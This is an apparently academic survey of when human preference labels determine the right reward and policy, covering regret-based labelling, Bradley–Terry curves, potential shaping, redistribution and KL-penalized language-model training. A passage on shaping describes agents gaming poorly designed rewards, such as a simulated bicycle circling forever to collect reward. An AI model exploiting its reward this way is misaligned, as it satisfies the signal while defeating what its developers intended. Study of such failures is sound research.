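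Error-free labels can fail to determine which behavior is best, as the gamble illustrates, and this can happen even when no chance is involved. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of −10 or finish a task in two steps. If each step has a reward of −4, finishing totals −8 and is better than stopping. If each step has a reward of −6, finishing totals −12 and is worse. Someone who compares one-step clips ranks the step above stopping in both cases, so the labels are identical.

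Another failure occurs in tasks whose episodes vary in length, even when labellers make informative errors. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of each step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem severely damaged policies in their experiments. Christiano and colleagues avoided it by giving every episode the same length.

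The remaining failure concerns the discount rate γ. If each clip contains a single step, as it does when labellers compare single responses from a language model, γ has no effect on the labels. But it can change which policy is optimal, because it determines how much immediate reward an agent should give up for later reward. This problem does not arise if the developer already knows γ, as Skalse and colleagues assume.

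As an alternative, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions in a clip. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state s, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterward. The regret of a fragment $\zeta$ is the total value that its actions give up:

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

and the probability that a labeller prefers fragment $\zeta_1$ to fragment $\zeta_2$ is

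$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\zeta_2) - \text{regret}(\zeta_1)\big)$$

Suppose one clip shows the robot taking two steps toward the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Each clip has a summed reward of −2, so under the summed-reward model a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong step wastes a move and requires another to undo it. Most people would surely prefer the first clip.

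Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels determine the set of optimal policies, even if some labels are wrong, provided that labellers compare every possible pair of clips. A clip has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The top-ranked clips are therefore the ones with only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state.

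The proof can infer this much from the labels because it makes strong assumptions about the labeller. To rank clips by regret, the labeller must already recognize optimal behavior, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when the labeller lacks expertise. The labeller must also ignore luck, preferring someone who sensibly declines a lottery ticket to someone who buys one and wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions.

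Another experiment compared the regret and summed-reward models on human labels. Crowd workers judged clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid, where it earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted the labels better and led to better policies. That supports the regret model for tasks where people can see the best route. The vehicle's moves had predictable results, so the experiment couldn't show whether people ignore luck.

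### Fitting the wrong model to the labels

If people judge by regret, most preference-based training uses the wrong model of how they judge. The training works anyway, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

Suppose a developer fits the summed-reward model to regret-based labels. The fitted function is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the developer then uses this function as the reward, no policy can have a return above 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by always taking actions that were optimal under the true reward. The mistaken reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount rate. It is also easy to optimize, since each action's immediate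 reward already reflects its long-term consequences.

A function fitted to finite data contains errors, which again cause problems when episodes vary in length. If the fitted values of the best actions are slightly above 0, an agent may be able to collect reward forever by going in circles, and if they are slightly below 0, it may end the episode too soon. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including clips that continue after the episode has ended, with no reward for the extra steps. This brought the best actions' values closer to 0, but not all the way.

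The two models of labelling are the same for single responses from a language model. A response's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best response to that prompt, and the subtracted amount cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The models differ over a conversation, where a labeller who judges by regret could prefer a clarifying question to a mediocre answer because the question leads to a better answer later. A labeller who judges only the reward of the current turn would ignore that later benefit.

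### When nobody knows the error curve

Turning choice frequencies into reward differences requires knowing the curve that connects them. Researchers usually assume the logistic curve, largely for convenience. Wang and colleagues show that a different curve can fit the same labels and lead to a different decision.

In their example, there are three outcomes. A labeller prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these figures if the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. So does a second curve with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. For a reward difference z, the second curve gives the better outcome a probability of 0.5 + z up to z = 0.3, and then rises about half as steeply:

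$$F(z) = 0.8 + 0.516\,(z - 0.3) \quad \text{for } z > 0.3$$

up to a maximum of 1. At z = 0.5, the difference between $s_1$ and $s_3$, this gives 0.903.

Now suppose an agent must choose between getting $s_2$ for certain and a lottery that gives $s_1$ with probability p and $s_3$ otherwise. $s_2$ has reward 0 under both sets of rewards, so the agent should take the lottery if its expected reward is positive.

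| Curve | Expected reward of the lottery | Lottery is better if | Value at p = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.233p − 1.386 | p > 0.621 | −0.024 |
| Second curve | 0.5p − 0.3 | p > 0.600 | +0.005 |

The best choice differs only if p lies between about 0.600 and 0.621. At 0.61, the agent should take the certain outcome under the logistic curve and the lottery under the other. (The published proof gives $s_1$ a probability of 0.39, at which the certain outcome is better under both curves. The two probabilities in the lottery seem to have changed places. Swapping them produces a reversal, though in the opposite direction from the one that the proof states.)

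The choice of curve matters little in this example because the two curves are fairly similar. At p = 0.61, choosing wrongly loses about 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Other curves could differ more. If a developer knows only that the probability of preferring one outcome to another rises with the reward difference, the three frequencies show only that the reward gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ is larger than the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$. The break-even point could then be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so an agent offered the lottery at p = 0.75 couldn't tell from these labels whether to take it.

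### Labels that give only the order

A similar problem arises in training language models, even without a lottery, because training has to trade off the quality of responses to some prompts against others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only the order of responses can always select the model its developer prefers.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. For example, the first model might answer a medical question better, while the second writes a better poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while another cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Both developers label every pair of responses identically. An algorithm that sees only those labels must select the same model for both, so one developer gets the model they don't prefer.

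The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it applies even when annotators agree. It does require a trade-off between prompts. If some available model gave the better answer to both prompts, both developers would choose it, and the order of the answers would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves such trade-offs because a model has limited capacity and must stay close to its reference policy. When they trained a model with direct preference optimization, the loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out examples while the average loss fell. Trade-offs could explain this, but so could overfitting or chance.

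They don't think the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the size of a reward difference from choice frequencies, solves the problem. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, although the second improvement matters far more. Real datasets also tend to contain only one label per pair, so the frequency can't be measured directly, and a reward model can estimate it only by pooling similar pairs.

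Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, then training a reward model to match the stated amounts. With enough labels, this method identifies the best available model if the amounts are accurate and value is proportional to money. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such answers and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary label. No money changed hands, so the answers may not reflect what people would pay.

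In one test, labellers said which they preferred of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on payment labels favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on order alone did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and order was usually enough in this test.

Full training runs gave similar results. The two models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but each did better on different kinds of pairs. The model trained on order favored the preferred response 51.1% of the time, and the model trained on payments did so 51.6% of the time. Weighting each pair by its stated payment raised the figures to 52.8% and 56.7%. The model trained on order did better on pairs that differed only in style.

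In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) examine how bad the worst case can be. They describe a language model as a set of skills learned before preference training, plus a rule that assigns each query to a skill. Preference training changes only the rule. The model cannot distinguish all queries, so it has to use the same skill for many of them.

The table below fills in numbers for one of their examples. The model treats all three queries alike and must choose a single skill.

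| Skill | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best choice overall, but it isn't the best on any single query. Error-free labels favor A over C on two of the three queries, and standard preference training picks A. A different algorithm couldn't reliably do better from these labels, because they would be the same if C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, and A would then be the right choice.

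Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any training algorithm and any starting model if there are far more queries than skills or internal representations of queries. Even with unlimited error-free labels, there is some set of values for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. The theorem does not establish how common such values are. Real language models can also distinguish a great many queries, and it is an open question how closely they match the theorem's assumptions.

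Still, Zhao and colleagues identify a plausible case in which labels could discourage a habit that helps overall. A model that stops to check and correct its reasoning will do better on hard problems but look long-winded on easy ones. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, usually preferred the answer without backtracking, though people might choose differently.

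They also prove a bad worst case for one kind of labelling error. Suppose that labellers choose between responses worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

This is another form of the Bradley–Terry model, with values in place of exponentials of rewards. Doubling the value of every response to one query leaves the choice probabilities for that query unchanged, so the labels show how responses to the same query compare, but not how much one query matters relative to another. With the usual logistic formula, the labels determine differences in reward, and the formula assumes that a difference of 1 means the same thing on every query. The ability to balance queries comes from that assumption as much as from the labels.

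Zhao and colleagues mention two partial remedies. Labellers could report a tie unless one response is much better, so that the label carries some information about the strength of the preference. The crowd in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it called two flailing walkers equally bad. Developers could also collect a few numerical ratings. A result from voting theory shows that the number of ratings needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of skills.

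### Recovering the policy without knowing the curve

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves that comparisons can determine the best policy even when the curve is completely unknown. Not knowing the curve is therefore a less serious problem than the three-outcome example suggests.

Kallus assumes that the probability of preferring one response is $F(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where F is an unknown curve that never falls as the difference grows. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. If KL divergence measures the distance, the solution has the same form as with a KL penalty, except that β is now whatever value uses up the allowed divergence. Doubling all the rewards doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged. Training therefore doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. (With a fixed β, it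 would, because larger rewards would push the policy further from the reference.)

Labels must still reveal the relative sizes of reward differences, and for this Kallus uses a simple fact about three responses. The difference between the first and third equals the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. Suppose that a mistaken curve distorts every difference z into m(z). The distorted differences have to add up too:

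$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

If this holds for enough values of u and v, an increasing function can satisfy it only by multiplying every difference by the same number. The mistake then affects only the scale, which doesn't matter.

This argument does not apply to the example from Wang and colleagues, which has only three outcomes and so only one sum to check. More comparisons would distinguish the two curves. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that the labeller will prefer A to C 94.1% of the time, and the second curve predicts 95.5%. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,200 labels of A against C.

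The theorem requires at least three possible responses to each prompt. The labelled pairs must include chains with a wide range of differences and cover the responses that the reference policy produces. Training must be able to reach the best policy, and the limit on divergence must be tight enough to constrain that policy.

Kallus's result is compatible with the impossibility proofs because the proofs break its assumptions in different ways. Error-free labels correspond to a curve that jumps from 0 to 1, so they give no differences in value to add up. In the ratio formula that Zhao and colleagues consider, the choice probability doesn't depend on the difference in value. Kallus's result also requires the same curve for all prompts. If people judge arithmetic more reliably than poetry, the same choice frequency reflects a different difference in value on each kind of prompt, and comparisons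 within each prompt can't correct for that.

### Adding anchor ratings

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, allow reliability to vary and collect a second kind of data to make up for it. In their model, each response has an average reward r and a spread s, which measures how much judgments of that response vary. The chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends on

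$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons can't determine both r and s. The comparisons stay the same if we add a constant to every r, or multiply every r and s by the same positive number. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, that number can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore don't determine how much each prompt matters. Whitfill and Slocum exploit this, as do Zhao and colleagues.

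The proposed solution is to rate individual responses against two fixed standards, or anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let the standards lie at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ on the reward scale. The share of ratings above each standard shows how many spreads the average lies above it, and these distances, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine both unknowns:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

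Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 1, and 84% of ratings call a response at least acceptable while 50% call it good. The 50% puts the response's average at 1, so r = 1. The 84% puts that average one spread above 0, so s = 1. A more divisive response might get 69% and 50%, which gives r = 1 and s = 2. In a direct comparison, people would split evenly between the two, and the result would not show that the second is riskier. The standards are the same for every prompt, so the ratings also put all prompts on one scale.

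In experiments, anchors usually improved reward models. Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the MultiPref dataset. Adding anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% to 80.4%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did better, at 59.3%. A separate, larger reward model also gave higher scores to policies trained with the anchored reward models.

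Strong language models or an existing reward model supplied the anchor labels, so the labels also gave the new reward model extra information about which responses are good. These gains may come from that information rather than from solving the identification problem. Collecting anchor ratings from the same people who supplied the comparisons would show how much of the improvement comes from the anchors themselves.

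## Reward differences that leave the best policy unchanged

Two labellers can have different rewards and still want the same policy. Some changes to a reward reverse many labels without affecting which policy is best. Others leave the best policy the same only while the environment stays the same, so a disagreement that made no difference in training can matter after deployment.

### Zero label agreement, same best policy

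Suppose an agent can take one of two actions from the start state. The action "short" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The action "long" gives no reward and leads to a middle state, where the only action, "finish", gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Later rewards count in full, so the best policy takes the long route, for a total reward of 3 rather than 2.

Potential shaping changes each step's reward by adding the credit of the state the step reaches and subtracting the credit of the state it leaves. In this example, the middle state has a credit of 3 and every other state has a credit of 0.

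| Step | Original reward | Change in credit | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| long | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| finish | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A labeller who compares single steps by their original rewards prefers finish to short, short to long, and finish to long. A labeller who uses the shaped rewards has the opposite preference on all three pairs, so label agreement is zero. But shaping doesn't change either route's total, so both labellers want the agent to take the long route.

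These disagreements are large. If the labellers make Bradley–Terry errors, then in the first pair of steps, the one using the original rewards prefers finish to short 73% of the time, while the one using the shaped rewards does so 12% of the time. But if a developer shows the same two people whole episodes, they agree completely, so label agreement is 0% or 100% depending on where the clips are cut.

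### Why shaping changes no decision

For a fragment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ in n steps, shaping changes the return to

$$G' = G + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The credits of the states in between cancel, as they do over a whole trajectory. Two clips of equal length therefore keep their order if they share a start state and an end state. The one-step clips in the example start or end in different states, which is why their order could reverse.

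Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action therefore remains the best, and each worse action falls short of it by as much as before. This holds whatever policy the agent follows afterward.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a safe way to give a learning agent hints. Careless hints can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius.

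In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then earn 1 in total, so without discounting the agent does best by going back and forth forever. Potential shaping prevents this. If each state's credit is 3 higher than the one before it, moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back has an extra penalty of 3, so no loop earns a positive total reward.

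Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the developer assumes more about the environment.

The credits must be zero when an episode ends. If taking "short" led to a separate end state with a credit of 2, the agent would receive a total reward of 4, more than the long route gives, because no later step would subtract that credit.

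Setting each state's credit to its optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is useful because the average shaped reward of an action is then its optimal advantage, so an agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. In the example, the middle state's credit of 3 is its optimal value. An agent that cares only about its next reward would choose short under the original rewards and long under the shaped ones. Knox and colleagues found that a developer can mistake the optimal advantage for the reward and still get the right policy. This is because the optimal advantage is the average of the true reward after shaping.

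Shaping can still affect training. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets ordinary rewards but starts with the credits included in its value estimates. Two rewards that differ only by shaping may therefore produce different policies if training stops early, even though the best policy is the same.

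### Moving reward between outcomes

The simplest harmless change is positive scaling, which multiplies all returns by the same positive number and so keeps the ranking of policies.

A less obvious difference moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose action a leads to x or y with equal probability, while action b always gives a reward of 1.5. Ines values a at 1 whichever outcome follows. Omar values it at 3 if it leads to x and −1 if it leads to y, which also averages 1, so both want the agent to choose b.

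Skalse and colleagues call this kind of difference S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards r and r′ differ by redistribution if every action has the same average immediate reward under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r'(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')\big] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

The average is over the next states the action can lead to. A step with zero probability contributes nothing to it, so redistribution can also change that step's reward by any amount.

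Ines and Omar agree on only one of the three possible comparisons. Both prefer b to "a ending in y". But Ines prefers b to "a ending in x" while Omar prefers the reverse, and Ines rates the two outcomes of a equally while Omar prefers x.

### Every change that preserves the best policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution. A developer who needs only the best policy can also tolerate other differences that change the order of the suboptimal policies, as long as none of them becomes optimal.

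Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes every change that keeps the same set of optimal policies. A new reward r′ has the same optimal policies as r if there is some function Ψ, giving a number for each state, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under r. If no such function exists, the optimal policies differ.

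We can use the formula to build r′ by first choosing any value Ψ(s) for each state. For each action that is optimal under r, we set the average reward so that this reward plus the expected discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, we choose any average reward that makes the same sum less than Ψ(s). Ψ then satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for r′, which defines a state's optimal value as the largest such sum over its actions. Ψ is therefore the optimal value function for r′, and the same actions are optimal under r′ as under r.

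For the agent with two routes, the conditions reduce to one inequality:

$$r(\text{long}) + r(\text{finish}) > r(\text{short})$$

Any three numbers that satisfy it give the same best policy. For example, rewards of −100 for short, 50 for long and −49 for finish satisfy it, since the long route totals 1.

The four responses that Mira and Tom ranked earlier are another example. No combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns Mira's rewards into Tom's, because they rank the inferior responses differently. But A is the only optimal response under both sets of rewards, which is all Theorem 3.2 requires.

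The wider set of changes would be safe if training always found the best policy. Skalse and colleagues caution that in practice it often doesn't, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. If training on Tom's rewards stopped at the second-best response, it would produce D, which Mira likes least.

### Policies that sometimes choose worse actions

The Boltzmann-rational policy is a common model of an agent that sometimes chooses worse actions. It sets the probability of each action from its optimal advantage:

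$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{A^*(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

The number α sets how random the policy is. In the two-route example, taking the short route loses 1 point, so with α = 1 the policy takes the long route 73% of the time.

Doubling every reward doubles that loss and raises the share to 88%, so this policy changes even though the best policy doesn't. Its action probabilities stay the same only if the long route is worth exactly 1 point more than the short route, whereas the best policy stays the same as long as the long route is worth more. Potential shaping preserves the action probabilities too, because the loss is still 1 under the shaped rewards that reversed every one-step label.

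Skalse and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 3.3. At a fixed α, two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. The same is true for policies that maximize return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

| What must stay the same | Reward changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities of a policy that makes such errors | Shaping and redistribution |
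| Ranking of all policies by expected return | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that satisfies Theorem 3.2 |

These results also show how much an observer can learn about a reward by watching an agent. The observer can learn more from an agent that makes these errors than from an optimal one, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how bad that mistake is, as it does with labelling errors.

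### Are the data good enough for the job?

Ambiguity about a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same policy. A developer can check this by listing the ways the reward could change without affecting its fit to the data, then checking whether any of them changes the policy. If one does, more data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity.

Many data sources determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors are enough, whether they compare fragments or whole trajectories, because they leave only shaping and the rewards of steps that never occur undetermined. Numerical scores for whole trajectories are enough for the same reason. Demonstrations by an agent that makes Boltzmann-rational errors are also enough, although they leave redistribution undetermined as well.

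Demonstrations by an optimal agent also determine the reward well enough to identify the best policy, if we assume, as Skalse and colleagues do, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least occasionally. Without this assumption, an action the demonstrator never takes might be just as good as the one it chose, so even a reward of zero everywhere fits the demonstrations. If the assumption is wrong, it does little harm, since at worst the learned reward treats some good actions as inferior.

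Error-free comparisons can fail the test when the environment is random. In the earlier gamble, a smaller prize changed the best action without changing any label.

Without randomness, comparisons of whole trajectories don't have this problem. Each sequence of actions from a given start produces a single trajectory, so the top-ranked trajectory shows the best sequence. With randomness, a policy produces a lottery over trajectories. Asking labellers to compare these lotteries directly would solve the problem in principle, but they may find this difficult.

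The test gives only a yes or a no, but a developer may want to know how much a failure could hurt performance. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure the performance lost by not knowing which of the remaining rewards is true. They then choose the option with the best worst-case performance across those rewards. They develop an algorithm for one task, judging which of two policies is better.

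These results assume that data is unlimited, that labellers fit the model, and that the developer uses the reward in the environment where the data came from.

### When the environment changes

Ines and Omar both want b because a is equally likely to lead to x or y. Suppose the agent moves from a simulator to a real machine, where a leads to x with probability 0.9. Ines still values a at 1. For Omar, its average value rises to

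$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 2.6$$

which is more than the 1.5 that b pays, so Omar now wants a. Even a smaller change would have been enough, because a becomes better for Omar once the probability of x exceeds 0.625.

Their labels on "a ending in x" and b had disagreed all along. That disagreement was harmless in the simulator, but a developer who assumed it would also be harmless on the machine would have been wrong.

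This warning appears only if labellers judge outcomes. Under the regret model of Knox and colleagues, labellers judge the decision to take a. That decision gives up 0.5 on average for both Ines and Omar, whichever outcome follows, so the two would agree on every label in the simulator and still want different actions on the machine.

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that when an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, redistributing the true reward can give the action any average reward in the new environment without changing its average in the old one. A single redistribution can do this for every such action at once.

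The proof comes down to solving two equations. Let u be the reward for a when it leads to x, v the reward when it leads to y, and L the chosen average in the new environment:

$$0.5u + 0.5v = 1, \qquad 0.9u + 0.1v = L$$

When the two probability distributions differ, the equations always have a solution. If L is 2.6, the solution is Omar's reward, with u = 3 and v = −1. If L is 10, it is u = 12.25 and v = −10.25. Observing the average reward of a in the old environment doesn't rule out either one.

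Skalse and Abate prove a related result. Whatever the true reward, some rewards that fit the data are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows, even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state.

That is a worst case, and a small change produces it only if the hidden rewards can be extreme. If the probability of x rises from 0.5 to 0.51, a is worth 2 only if the rewards are 51 for x and −49 for y. If a developer knows that the two rewards differ by at most 4, b is sure to stay best until the probability of x passes 0.625. Whether a small difference between simulator and machine is dangerous therefore depends on how much the rewards of an action's outcomes could differ, compared with the gap between the best action and the next best.

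The theorem also applies only to data that redistribution leaves unchanged. Such data include demonstrations and regret-based labels, but not comparisons in which labellers add up the rewards of what happened. With Bradley–Terry errors, those comparisons would show that Omar values x and y differently. But no label collected in the simulator would show what either person thinks of an outcome that was impossible there, such as a new state z that a could lead to on the real machine.

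Shaping, by contrast, still leaves the best policy unchanged when outcome probabilities change. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all distributions over trajectories in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. Suppose that "long" now fails half the time, ending the episode with no reward. Under both the original and the shaped rewards, the long route is then worth 1.5 on average, and the agent should switch to the short route.

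The shaping formula contains γ, so a reward shaped for one discount rate can have a different best policy from the original reward under another rate. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the long route is worth 1.5 under the original reward and the short route is worth 2, so the short route is best. Under the shaped reward, the long route is best because all of its reward comes on the first step, which keeps its value at 3.

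The general reason is a leftover term. If a developer shapes a reward using discount rate $\gamma_1$ but trains an agent with $\gamma_2$, the result is the same as adding

$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

to the true reward of each step and then shaping correctly. A large enough credit can make this term matter however close the two rates are. Give the middle state a credit of −100, so that long pays −100 and finish pays 103. With no discounting, the long route still totals 3. With a discount rate of 0.99, it is worth 1.97 and loses to the short route, although under the original reward it is worth 2.97 and wins. Skalse and Abate prove that no data source that shaping leaves unchanged can guarantee the right policy under a new discount rate, provided that the agent's actions affect which state comes next.

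Assumptions about the true reward can remove some of this ambiguity. For example, if a developer knows that only one kind of step has any reward, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping. But Skalse and Abate point out that such an assumption helps only if it is true and the training method respects it.

The common assumption that reward depends only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, because reward can no longer be moved between outcomes. This would make the model's reward unique but not correct for Omar, whose reward also depends on what happens next. After training in the simulator, the model would assign a reward of 1 to action a and keep that value on the real machine, where Omar would want 2.6.

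### Combining sources and environments

A second source of data helps if it reveals changes that the first one misses. By Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues, if each source can rule out some reward that fits the other, together they narrow down the reward further than either does alone. For example, the expected return of every action would reveal shaping but not redistribution, while the total reward of every episode would reveal redistribution but not all forms of shaping.

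With unlimited data, adding a source that misses the same reward differences as the existing data reveals nothing more about the reward, however different the source looks. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments instead, because most of the sources they study leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined in a single environment.

Observing their choices in two environments is enough to tell Ines and Omar apart. Suppose both are Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, and an observer knows that b is worth 1.5 to both. In the simulator, both choose a 38% of the time. On the real machine, Ines chooses a 38% of the time and Omar chooses it 75% of the time. The observer can infer from Omar's choices that a is worth 1 to him on average in the simulator and 2.6 on the machine. Solving the two equations above with these values gives Omar's reward for each outcome.

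Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations for learning a reward. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment where demonstrations should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In their setting, reward depends only on state and action, but demonstrations from one environment can still leave part of the reward undetermined.

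In one experiment, they generated sets of ten random environments with the same reward. In some sets, every pair of environments differed to a similar degree, while in others the differences were uneven. They collected 100 simulated expert demonstrations from each set and tested the learned rewards on 1,000 environments not used in training. The table gives the largest loss in any test environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

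| Training method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| In turn, then chosen by information | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Chosen by information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the expert in one fixed environment, no reward | 15.1 | 20.0 |

On the evenly varied sets, variety made a large difference, but the method of choosing environments made little. Choosing well mattered much more on the uneven sets, because taking the environments in turn wasted many demonstrations on environments that revealed similar things.

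The last row of the table shows that a learned reward does not always transfer better than copied behavior. With data from just one environment, the learned reward did worse on new environments than copying the expert's actions. When Villin and colleagues made all the training environments give the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well on those environments.

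The expert couldn't succeed in some of the most informative environments. In a set of mazes, the method often chose layouts where walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. When the method chose mazes for their information from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

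More demonstrations cannot remove all of the error. Villin and colleagues bound the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms, the first of which shrinks with more demonstrations. The second depends on features of the reward that matter in the new environment but are not revealed by any training environment, so only a different set of training environments can reduce it. These experiments use small simulated environments and an expert who follows the assumed model exactly, so they don't show how many environments a developer would need with human demonstrators or labellers.

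## Which reward differences language-model training ignores

Most of the reward changes described so far involve later states or chance outcomes. Neither arises when a language model answers a single prompt, because the prompt is the starting state, the response is the only action, and the episode then ends. But the KL penalty makes the size of the rewards matter, and several popular training methods discard some or all of the information about their size.

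### The policy that the KL penalty selects

For a single prompt x, KL-penalized training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The example of Mira and Tom used the optimal policy for this objective without deriving it. For the derivation, Rafailov and colleagues define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

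where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving the first equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

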